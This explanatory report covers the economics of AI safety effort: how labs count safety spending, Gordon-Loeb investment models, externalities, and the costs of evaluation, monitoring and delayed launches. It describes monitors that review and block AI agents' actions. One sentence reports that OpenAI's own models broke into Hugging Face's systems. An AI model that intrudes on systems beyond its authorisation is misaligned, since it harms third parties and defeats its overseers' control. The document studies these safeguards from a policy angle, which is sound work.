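# How deployment economics shape the safety effort that firms supply

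## What safety effort is and how it is counted

A company that has finished training an AI model can release it now or spend another month testing it. The extra month costs money in salaries, computer time and sales lost to rivals, but it may reveal a fault that would have hurt somebody. Drug companies face the same decision before selling a medicine, as do software makers before releasing each new version. The decision recurs after release, when the firm chooses how closely to monitor the product and how quickly it wants to be able to withdraw it.

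Safety effort is the money, staff, time and compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models) that a firm gives to safety work. Capability spending is what the firm spends to make the product more powerful or more useful. The two draw on the same budget and often on the same engineers and chips. How much safety a firm supplies therefore depends a good deal on the economics of deployment: what the safety work costs, how much of the harm from an accident the firm would have to pay for, what its competitors do and what the law requires. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have made such choices for only a few years, while software makers and drug companies have made them for decades.

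### Evaluation, monitoring and oversight

Evaluation is testing a product for dangerous abilities or behaviour, mostly before release. Software engineers feed a program malformed input to see whether it fails in a way an intruder could exploit, and drug companies run clinical trials. An AI lab might give a model hacking tasks and see how far it gets. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was then preparing, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, so such a result can delay a launch.

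Monitoring is watching a product in use for misuse, faults or harm. Automatic crash reports do this for software. In medicine it is called pharmacovigilance. The company collects reports of harm from doctors and patients and looks for patterns that the trials were too small to show. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI version in use at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude rates the conversation, giving the kind of harm involved, if any, and a priority for human review. On one recent model, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

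Oversight covers the people, rules and powers that let a firm review, stop or correct a product. A software maker has it if a release manager can block a faulty version and the company can send a repair to every customer. A drug company has it if a safety committee can halt a trial or take a medicine off the market. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

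Monitoring and oversight overlap in practice. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives figures for Anthropic's checks on the AI agents it uses internally. One system inspects actions before the agents carry them out, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. Another reviews transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Blocking actions is oversight and reviewing transcripts is monitoring, but a firm's accounts could easily record both as a single item.

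### Four units, four answers

Firms and outsiders count safety effort in money, staff, compute or time. To compare firms of different sizes, they usually divide that amount by a stated total to get a safety share.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 research staff, 150 of whom work on safety. Its research uses 100 million chip-hours a year, including 3 million used by the safety staff. Each employee costs $500,000 a year and each chip-hour costs $3. The lab's latest model took 40 weeks from the start of training to release, and the last two weeks were spent on safety tests.

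| Unit | Total | Safety part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| Compute | 100 million chip-hours | 3 million chip-hours | 3% |
| Money | $800 million | $84 million | 10.5% |
| Time | 40 weeks | 2 weeks | 5% |

All four shares describe the same lab. The gap between 15% and 3% arises because a safety researcher at this lab uses 20,000 chip-hours a year, while everyone else uses about 114,000 each, because training a large model takes far more compute than testing one. Safety's share of spending lies between the two and depends on the size of the compute bill. If the lab used ten times as much compute next year, with the same staff and the same 3% of compute going to safety, safety's share of spending would fall from 10.5% to 4.7%.

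Compute has become the favoured unit in proposals for public reporting, mainly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants third-party auditors to verify regular reports of how a lab divides its compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. But compute can be a poor measure of safety effort even when it is easy to verify. According to IT之家, Anthropic itself cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so the compute share does not capture all of its safety work.

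A lab's reported safety share also depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical disclosure in which 64% of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse, and most of the rest to customers. If all of the "other research" is safety work, a press release could give the safety share as 4% of all compute, just under 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute with the misuse classifiers included.

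People who can't see a lab's accounts have to estimate its safety effort from proxies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* takes the titles of each lab's published research, uses a language model to judge how likely each is to concern safety, and tracks the proportion over time. The result depends on what each company chooses to publish and where. The study advises readers to discount the gap between Google DeepMind and its rivals, because an entry in an index of papers differs from a post on a company's front page.

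### Work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell

Even with the unit and the total settled, somebody has to decide which work counts as safety, and some of the most important work at an AI lab is hard to classify. After its first round of training, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A model that does what people ask is safer than one that does something else, and it is also the only kind that customers will pay for. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of one of the company's research teams, describes work that covers both safety and usefulness to customers. The team develops ways to train Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", works on the assistant's persona, and tests models for unexpected behaviour.

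In the invented lab, suppose that 60 of the 150 safety staff do this kind of training. Leaving them out of the safety count lowers the share by staff from 15% to 9%. Suppose too that the training runs that apply their methods use 5 million chip-hours, which the lab counts as capability work. Counting those hours as safety instead raises the share by compute from 3% to 8%, and neither reclassification changes the work the lab does.

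Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose three tests for a definition that would be used to limit, by law or by voluntary commitment, the compute that AI companies use to improve capabilities. First, cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should stay true even when companies reframe their work to escape the label. Third, the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases.

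Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because they want companies to be free to use the remaining compute for safety, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and information. They therefore exclude some categories from the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would give up either exemption if it made the definition too hard to apply.

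In doubtful cases, Dean and Larsen would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. Instruction training would presumably count as capabilities under that rule. They explicitly count compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. They would also have each company describe a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, so that readers can judge the sorting.

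This rule is sensible for a cap but is a bad measure of safety effort, and Westover and Sheffield do not propose it as a measure. It understates safety work by design. It also treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for rationing chips. But much safety effort needs little compute, such as people reading transcripts, writing up risks, or arguing over whether to delay a launch.

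The purpose of a count also affects its result in other settings. A lab that wants to look careful has a reason to count mixed work as safety. A developer that becomes regulated once its compute passes a threshold has a reason to do less testing if test runs count towards the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses this problem and looks for a counting method that is practical, is hard to game, and does not discourage responsible risk management. Anthropic counted cautiously in its own published safety figure, which was about 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026. According to IT之家, the company left out mixed work and the compute for its safety classifiers.

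### Spending is not the same as safety

Money, staff, compute and time are inputs. The public cares about outcomes, chiefly fewer and smaller accidents, and more inputs do not reliably improve them. A firm can hire fifty testers who look for the wrong faults. A product can also cause more accidents in a year when safety spending rises because ten times as many people used it, so accidents per use are usually a better measure than total accidents.

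Safety effort also changes how much misuse gets recorded. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment, in which the model that holds a conversation also judges it, has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Anthropic has used it since June 2026, and a chart of detected misuse would rise at that point even if actual misuse had stayed flat or fallen. The judgements improve as the models do, so capability spending also buys some safety that no safety budget will show. Rising effort is therefore weak evidence of fewer accidents, and safety may have improved even if its share of spending is flat.

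### Who pays, and for what

In the earlier example of the month of testing, an accident with the new model might do $1 billion of harm. The firm would lose $200 million of that through damages, refunds and lost customers, which is its private loss. The other $800 million would fall on people whom the firm never compensates, and is external harm.

Suppose the first week of tests and repairs cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 6%, which reduces expected harm by $40 million. By the fourth week the testers have found the obvious faults, and their work lowers the chance only from 3% to 2.5%, which reduces expected harm by $5 million. Economists call the gain from one more unit of effort its marginal return, and it can be far below the average. The four weeks together reduce expected harm by $75 million, or nearly $19 million a week, but that average doesn't show whether the fourth week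 was worth its cost. The firm itself saves only $1 million from the fourth week, because that is the share of the $5 million in expected harm that it would have paid for.

Safety costs also differ in whether they grow with a product's use. A set of tests that costs $5 million per model is a fixed cost, which the firm pays once whether it serves a thousand people or a hundred million. That works out to half a cent per conversation over a billion conversations, and a twentieth of a cent over ten billion. A misuse check that costs a tenth of a cent per conversation is a per-use cost, so its total rises from $1 million to $10 million over the same range. Engineers often express the per-use cost of AI safeguards as compute overhead, the extra compute a safeguard needs as a percentage of the compute for the work it covers. Zhang and colleagues keep the overhead of self-assessment low by reusing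 the conversation the system already holds in memory, so each check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output.

### Telling an effect from a trend

It is hard to tell whether an accident or a new law led firms to raise their safety effort, because effort may have been rising anyway. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

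In a hypothetical example, ten software firms suffer a data breach and ten similar firms do not. From the year before the breach to the year after, average security staff rises from 20 to 29 at the breached firms and from 22 to 26 at the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the others' increase of four from the breached firms' increase of nine, which puts the effect of the breach at five extra staff. Looking only at the breached firms would put it at nine, and comparing the two groups only in the year after would put it at three.

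That answer assumes that both groups would have grown by the same number without the breach. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually look at whether the groups grew by similar amounts in several earlier years. They also worry about spillovers. If the unbreached firms each hired one extra person out of fear after reading the news, then ordinary growth was three, the true effect on the breached firms was six, and the method has understated it. Spillovers are a particular problem for studying frontier labs because there are only a handful of them, they watch each other closely, and an accident at one is likely to alarm the rest, which leaves few unaffected firms to compare with.

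## How a firm decides how much safety to buy

In the earlier example of a month of testing, the fourth week saved the firm $1 million in expected losses. A firm that cared only about profit would run that week of tests only if it cost less than $1 million. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this reasoning into a formal model of a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. The paper noted that the model could also give insight into protecting other assets.

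### The last dollar

The firm's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach to the firm multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. In the examples below, an attack is certain, so L is the cost of a breach. Extra spending is z, and S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

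Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable and that the probability stays at v if the firm spends nothing. They also assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes.

Without extra spending the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z reduces this to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

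[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

To find the best level of spending, z*, take the derivative with respect to z and set it to zero:

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1.

Here S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending, so the left side is the reduction in expected loss from the last dollar spent. The firm keeps spending until the next dollar would reduce expected loss by only a dollar. If even the first dollar would reduce it by less than that, the firm spends nothing.

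To get numbers out of this, somebody has to choose a breach function. Gordon and Loeb work with two families:

- Class I: S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1. The best spending is z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α.
- Class II: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0. The best spending is z* = ln[1/(−αvL ln v)]/(α ln v).

In both formulas, α measures how much protection a dollar buys, and β does the same in the first. If a formula gives a negative number, the firm spends nothing.

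The two families differ on how much to spend on very vulnerable systems. Under Class I, a more vulnerable system always justifies at least as much spending. Under Class II, justified spending rises with vulnerability and then falls back to zero, because money does little for a system that is almost certain to fail. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend something only if the vulnerability v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. They also describe a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where the news can leak from so many places that even mild secrecy may cost more than it is worth. A firm could therefore know that its product is dangerous and still have no financial reason to make it safer, if the available fixes are poor.

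For example, a Class I function with v = 0.4, α = 0.1 and β = 1 gives a breach probability of 0.4/(0.1z + 1), where z is the firm's spending in millions of dollars. If a breach would cost the firm $100 million, it expects to lose $40 million when it spends nothing. The next dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by 4/(0.1z + 1)² dollars, which is $4 at the start and $1 once spending reaches $10 million, so the firm stops there. It has halved the chance of a breach to 20% and cut its total expected cost, including the spending, from $40 million to $30 million. Spending another $20 million would halve the chance again but reduce the expected loss by only $10 million.

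### The 37% ceiling and its critics

The firm in this example spends 10 against an expected loss of 40, or 25% of it. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their families the best spending is below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL. For Class I with β = 1, the maximum is 25%, which a firm reaches only when αvL = 4, as it does here.

They left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions, and it doesn't. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, published in 2006, but points out that they depart considerably from the original assumptions. In one of Hausken's cases, the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more, before returns diminish.

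Willemson stayed closer to the original model. He used the function v(1 − z/b)^k, in which the firm can remove the danger completely by spending b. With k just above 2, the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. The model doesn't allow complete safety, so he replaced the end of the curve with a tail that never quite reaches zero, which leaves the best spending unchanged. When he also dropped the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, he could push the figure arbitrarily close to 100%. In that extreme case, the firm should spend so much because it can buy nearly complete protection for slightly less than its expected loss.

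The ceiling does hold under a stronger condition called log-convexity, which means that the logarithm of the breach probability is a convex function of spending. Each extra dollar then removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, credit Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge with independently proving that the ceiling holds under this condition. Lelarge (2012), *Coordination in Network Security Games*, gives a short proof. Let z* be the best level of spending and p the breach probability at that level, so that the remaining expected loss is pL. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/(pL) of what remains. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected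 loss vL must have been at least pL × e^(z*/pL). If r = z*/pL, then z* is at most vL × re^(−r). Since re^(−r) is never more than 1/e, z* is at most vL/e.

Lelarge also explains why the condition might hold in practice. Suppose an attacker has to get past several independent safeguards, each of which multiplies the chance of a breach by some fraction. If a firm buys the most cost-effective safeguards first, each further dollar reduces that chance by a smaller percentage. The condition is less plausible when safeguards depend on each other. Software that flags misuse achieves little until somebody reads the flags, so spending on reviewers may remove a larger share of the risk than spending on the software did.

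Fixed costs can also push spending above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so even a small extra sum buys some security. In the worked example, spending leaves the firm 10 better off. If it first had to pay 12 to set up a testing team, it would spend nothing. At a fixed cost of 8, it would set up the team and spend 18 in total, or 45% of the expected loss.

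The 37% figure is therefore a poor benchmark for a real budget. It is an upper limit that holds only under particular conditions, it covers only spending beyond the firm's existing measures, and it is based only on the firm's own losses.

### When other people bear the harm

If the breach that costs the firm 100 also costs other people 300, the firm still spends 10, because its own loss is unchanged. Putting the whole loss of 400 into the same formula gives 30, the level of spending that is best for everyone together. Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended their model to external harm in this way in 2015. The 37% ceiling then applies to the expected harm to everyone, so each extra dollar of expected external harm raises the ceiling by about 37 cents.

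With these numbers, the formula for the firm's spending simplifies to 2√L − 10. The table keeps the total harm from a breach at 400 and varies how much of it the firm pays.

| Loss the firm bears | Safety spending | Chance of a breach | Expected harm to everyone | Harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 40% | 160 | 160 |
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 80 | 90 |
| 225 | 20 | 13% | 53 | 73 |
| 400 | 30 | 10% | 40 | 70 |

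At a private loss of 25, the first dollar of safety saves the firm exactly one dollar, so the firm has no reason to start spending. This can happen even when everyone involved is prudent and well informed. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), likewise described private underinvestment in cybersecurity as potentially rational, because some of the damage falls on others.

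The first increases in a firm's private loss account for most of the reduction in combined cost. Raising the firm's share from a sixteenth of the harm to a quarter lowers that cost by 70, out of a possible 90. Raising its private loss from 225 to the full 400 lowers the cost by only about 3. How much of the reduction comes early depends on the breach function, but diminishing returns tend to produce this pattern. This is somewhat reassuring if no court or regulator can make a firm pay for everything.

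When safety work becomes cheaper, firms that already do it may spend less on it, while other firms may start. Suppose that better tools double the protection each dollar buys, so that α rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The firm with 100 at stake cuts its spending from 10 to 9.1, and its chance of a breach falls from 20% to 14%. If the tools were instead half as good as at first, it would spend 8.3 and face a 28% chance. Its budget changes little across the three cases, although its risk doubles between the best tools and the worst. The firm with only 25 at stake raises its spending from nothing to about 2 when the tools improve.

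### When one firm's care depends on another's

So far the firm's risk has depended only on its own spending, but firms that share networks, suppliers or a reputation can also suffer from each other's failures. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this problem, starting with airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in but may still receive a dangerous one from another carrier.

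In a simple example, two identical firms can each lose 100, and only once. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach and, if its partner is also unprotected, a 10% chance that trouble spreads from the partner. Protection costs 19 and removes the direct risk but not the risk from the partner. If the partner is protected, buying protection lowers a firm's risk from 20% to zero, which saves 20 on average, more than the protection costs. If the partner is unprotected, the same purchase lowers the risk from 28% to 10%, which saves only 18 on average, less than the protection costs.

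The two firms therefore have two stable outcomes, which economists call Nash equilibria. Either both protect themselves, at a cost of 19 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 28 each. Both would prefer the first outcome, but neither gains by protecting itself alone. With nine unprotected partners instead of one, protection would save a firm less than 8. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations a firm's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

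Real firms differ, which can help. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for "tipping", where a change by some firms leads the others to change too. If one of the two firms could protect itself for 15, it would do so whatever its partner did, and protection would then be worth 19 to the partner. Where no firm moves first, Kunreuther and Heal's 2002 working paper suggests regulation, taxes or coordination through bodies such as industry associations.

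Interdependence can also lead one firm to take less care because another takes more. Lelarge traces this line of information security research to Hal Varian's 2004 work on free riding. Suppose two firms rely on a shared system whose safety depends on their combined spending, and each would lose 100 in a breach. With the breach function used earlier, each firm wants total spending of 10, so if one already spends 10, the other spends nothing. Together they would be better off spending a total of 18.

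In both cases firms buy too little safety, but they respond to each other in opposite ways. When one more airline screens carefully, the others gain more from their own screening, whereas when one firm puts more money into the shared system, its partner can spend less. AI labs could plausibly face either situation. If an accident at any lab would bring the same restrictions on all of them, each lab gains less from being careful when a rival is careless, apart from any pressure to beat that rival to market. But if one lab publishes a good method for detecting misuse, others can copy it and spend less on their own research.

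### What society might pay to reduce AI risk

A whole society could, in principle, apply Gordon and Loeb's stopping rule. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies a similar rule to the risk that AI kills everyone. US government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

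Jones also models how much spending would reduce the risk, because being willing to pay that much doesn't mean the money would achieve anything. In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending. Half of that risk can't be removed, and spending a year's output would remove half of the rest. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

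Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,000 per American per year. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present population is also counted.

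Jones then ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges, such as an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in 33.1% of them, mostly those in which the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. As in Gordon and Loeb's model, spending nothing is optimal when the first dollar isn't worth more than it costs.

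The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Jones has a well-established figure for the value of a life and surveys of researchers for the size of the risk, but no comparable evidence on how much risk a given sum would remove. The simulations instead assume a range, from no effect to a year's output removing 99% of the removable risk. The model also assumes that society will develop AI, so it doesn't compare spending on safety with building the technology more slowly. The estimate gives good reason to think the right amount could be very large, but much weaker support for any particular percentage.

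It is even less of a guide to what a company would choose. A 1% chance of losing a company worth $1 trillion costs its owners $10 billion in expectation. At Jones's $100,000 a person, the same risk costs some 340 million Americans about $34 trillion. The owners would die too, but counting their own lives adds only $100,000 per owner to the private cost. Jones concludes that the labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Jones also raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

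### Where the calculation breaks down

A firm needs to know v, L and the shape of the breach function before it can use this model. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, and that potential losses, especially huge ones, are also hard to estimate. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of their families of breach functions describes any real system. The Class I form has a little more support in AI. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives the same form from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grow. But Tsoy applies it to everyday failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

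Misjudging v can greatly change how much a firm spends on safety. In the worked example, a firm with 100 at stake spends nothing if it believes v is 10%, 10 if it believes 40%, and 20 if it believes 90%. If v is actually 40%, the firm that believes 90% ends up 3.3 worse off than if it had known the true value, and the firm that believes 10% ends up 10 worse off. When a breach does 400 of harm in total, society loses even more from the underspending but benefits from the overspending.

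A firm that is unsure of v will also learn from accidents. If a breach leads it to raise its estimate from 10% to 40%, spending goes from zero to 10, even though the law and the firm's share of the harm haven't changed. The original model covers a single period, so it can't include this learning. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that arrive in clusters over time. In that model, a budget that responds to recent attacks does better than a fixed one. So a rise in spending after an incident could be a sensible response to new information, and doesn't by itself show that the firm had been negligent before.

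Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who decides how many times to try, given the cost of each attempt and the gain from success. If an attempt costs 1 and success is worth 10, an attacker with a 20% chance per attempt will try between three and four times, which raises the overall chance of a breach to 55%. Below a chance of about 9.5% per attempt, the attacker gives up because attacking no longer pays. Security spending can therefore have a large payoff once it is high enough to deter attacks, and Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is generally well above the level given by Gordon and Loeb's model. This applies to deliberate misuse but not to design faults, which involve no attacker to deter.

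Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they think that decision-makers facing one would no longer be risk-neutral. Somebody who fears ruin will pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, which would raise spending on safety. But a company can't lose more than it has, which lowers it. If the firm in the example had assets of only 25, its owners would lose 25 whether a breach did 400 of harm or 4,000, and in either case they would spend nothing on safety.

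Finally, managers make a firm's decisions, and their interests can differ from the owners'. Gordon and Loeb say they left out the conflict between senior management and the head of information security. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, and who expects to have moved on before anything goes wrong, might act as though a breach would cost 25 and ask for no safety budget. A security chief who would take the blame might act as though it would cost 400 and ask for 30, as might a founder who cares about harm to strangers. An outsider who saw the firm spend 10 could not tell whether somebody had calculated that figure or these people had compromised on it. Changes in spending are easier to interpret than its level. If a new law or a public accident raises the loss the people in charge expect to bear, the budget should rise whatever their motives, unless the loss is still too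 small to justify any spending.

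## What evaluation and monitoring cost a firm that sells AI

Safety costs a firm that sells AI money in five ways, although Gordon and Loeb's model treats it as a single sum. The firm tests the model before release, monitors it in use, delays launches, loses some customers, and sometimes leaves an ability out of the product. Testing is mostly a fixed cost, and monitoring is a per-use cost. The other three are largely lost income, so they are easy to leave out of a safety budget even when they are the largest.

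### Tests before release

Computer time for a single test can be cheap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by a British and an American government institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Forkast, one part of the evaluation was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the test would cost $5,000 if every attempt reached the limit.

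A hundred tests of that size on each of ten successive versions of a model would cost $5 million. Twenty specialists to design the tests and interpret the results would add $10 million a year, at the $500,000 per employee assumed earlier. These figures are invented, but an outside estimate for a related job is of the same order of magnitude. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) quotes experts' estimate that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate a break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models.

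A firm has to recover such costs before its next model replaces the current one, which may happen soon. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably failed to earn back its development costs during its four months as the company's leading model. If a firm releases three models a year and tests each one from scratch, it pays the fixed cost of testing three times.

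### Monitoring and the 20% figure

In August 2026 OpenAI published an estimate that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, so monitoring 100 chip-hours of work takes about 20 more. OpenAI added that the figure varies substantially between workloads.

OpenAI expanded the monitoring system after the Hugging Face incident. It covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra, a model not yet on sale, used tools. The 20% overhead therefore applied to internal work, not to every customer's conversation. If the monitored work took a quarter of a lab's compute, the overhead would add 5% to the lab's total compute.

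eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the overhead as dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models. This overstates it. Twenty chip-hours out of 120 is a sixth, and only of the compute that runs monitored work.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the overhead. eWeek attributes this to a spokesperson, who said the company would not pass the cost on directly. OpenAI could still pass it on indirectly, for example by cutting prices more slowly than it otherwise would. In the short run, though, the overhead reduces OpenAI's profits or uses chips that could have gone to other research.

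The overhead for customer traffic may be quite different. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, a lab uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 4% to run misuse classifiers, an overhead of 21% on serving. Anthropic's self-assessment method, described earlier, should cost much less per conversation.

### Delay, lost customers and missing abilities

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, so OpenAI could still use many of its staff and chips. When it moved paused work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

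Delaying a finished product could cost far more than testing it. Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million a month more gross profit than the one it replaces. A two-week delay then costs about $100 million, compared with $15 million for the tests and specialists in the earlier example. The actual cost also depends on whether the next model is delayed too. If the next model arrives on schedule, a model that would have been the leading product for four months, as GPT-5 was, loses about an eighth of that time. If the whole schedule moves back, the delayed model keeps its four months, but every later model arrives late.

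Safety work can also drive customers away. Some businesses want their supplier to promise to keep no record of what they send. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, while the safety systems compatible with that promise had judged each interaction separately. OpenAI previewed a new system meant to work across interactions and keep the promise, rather than withdrawing the promise and risking the loss of those customers. This replaces some lost sales with an engineering expense.

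Lost sales are hard to count because customers who leave rarely give a reason. The loss depends mainly on whether they leave for good. Suppose a firm makes 60 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales. If its filter blocks 1% of harmless paid requests, the firm loses 0.6 cents per dollar of sales. If the annoyance also drives away 2% of its business, it loses about another 1.2 cents.

The clearest published figure for capability given up comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version that kept this material scored 90.5% on Moonshot's own hacking test, which uses flaws in real software, while the released version scored 81%. The released version still scored far higher than Kimi K3, which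 had been released three months earlier and scored 33.3%.

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the files that anyone can download to run the models. It cannot monitor or recall the downloaded copies, so most of its safety effort has to come before release.

The commercial cost was probably small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a company test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from about 56% for K3. Some buyers, such as security firms, will miss the lost skills because they look for the same flaws as criminals do. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the hacking test, so both those buyers and criminals can use that model instead.

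The coding scores do not show whether the cuts also reduced ordinary programming skill, because K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, which could have hidden a loss. Comparing the versions with and without the cuts on the same coding tests would answer the question.

### The same overhead on different margins

How easily a firm can afford a per-use cost depends on how much it makes on each sale. Suppose a firm spends 40 cents on compute to serve a customer who pays $1, leaving 60 cents of gross profit. A safeguard that raises compute spending by 20% costs 8 cents and reduces gross profit to 52 cents. If the compute costs 80 cents instead, the same safeguard costs 16 cents and reduces gross profit from 20 cents to 4.

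| Compute cost per $1 of revenue | Gross profit before | Gross profit after 20% overhead | Fall in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 70 cents | 64 cents | 9% |
| 40 cents | 60 cents | 52 cents | 13% |
| 65 cents | 35 cents | 22 cents | 37% |
| 80 cents | 20 cents | 4 cents | 80% |

If compute took more than about 83 cents of each dollar of revenue, adding the safeguard would make the firm lose money on every sale. The 65-cent and 30-cent rows roughly match OpenAI in January 2024 and October 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* relays a report that in October 2025 the company kept 70% of its revenue after paying for the compute that served paying users, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and double the January 2024 figure. A safeguard on all of that compute would have taken more than a third of the gross profit in early 2024 and less than a tenth by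 late 2025. Cheaper inference can make monitoring more affordable even if monitoring becomes no more efficient.

This margin on compute excludes many other costs. According to Bergen (2025), the same report found that OpenAI had better margins than Anthropic on paid accounts, while Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI barely broke even in the GPT-5 period after salaries, marketing and other operating costs, before paying for any research. A company in that position has little profit left to absorb 6 cents on the dollar, even if its margin on compute is high.

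### What growth does to the bill

As a firm grows, it can spread the cost of its tests over more sales, but its monitoring bill grows with its sales. The next table combines the $15 million for tests with a 20% monitoring overhead on serving costs of 40 cents per dollar of revenue.

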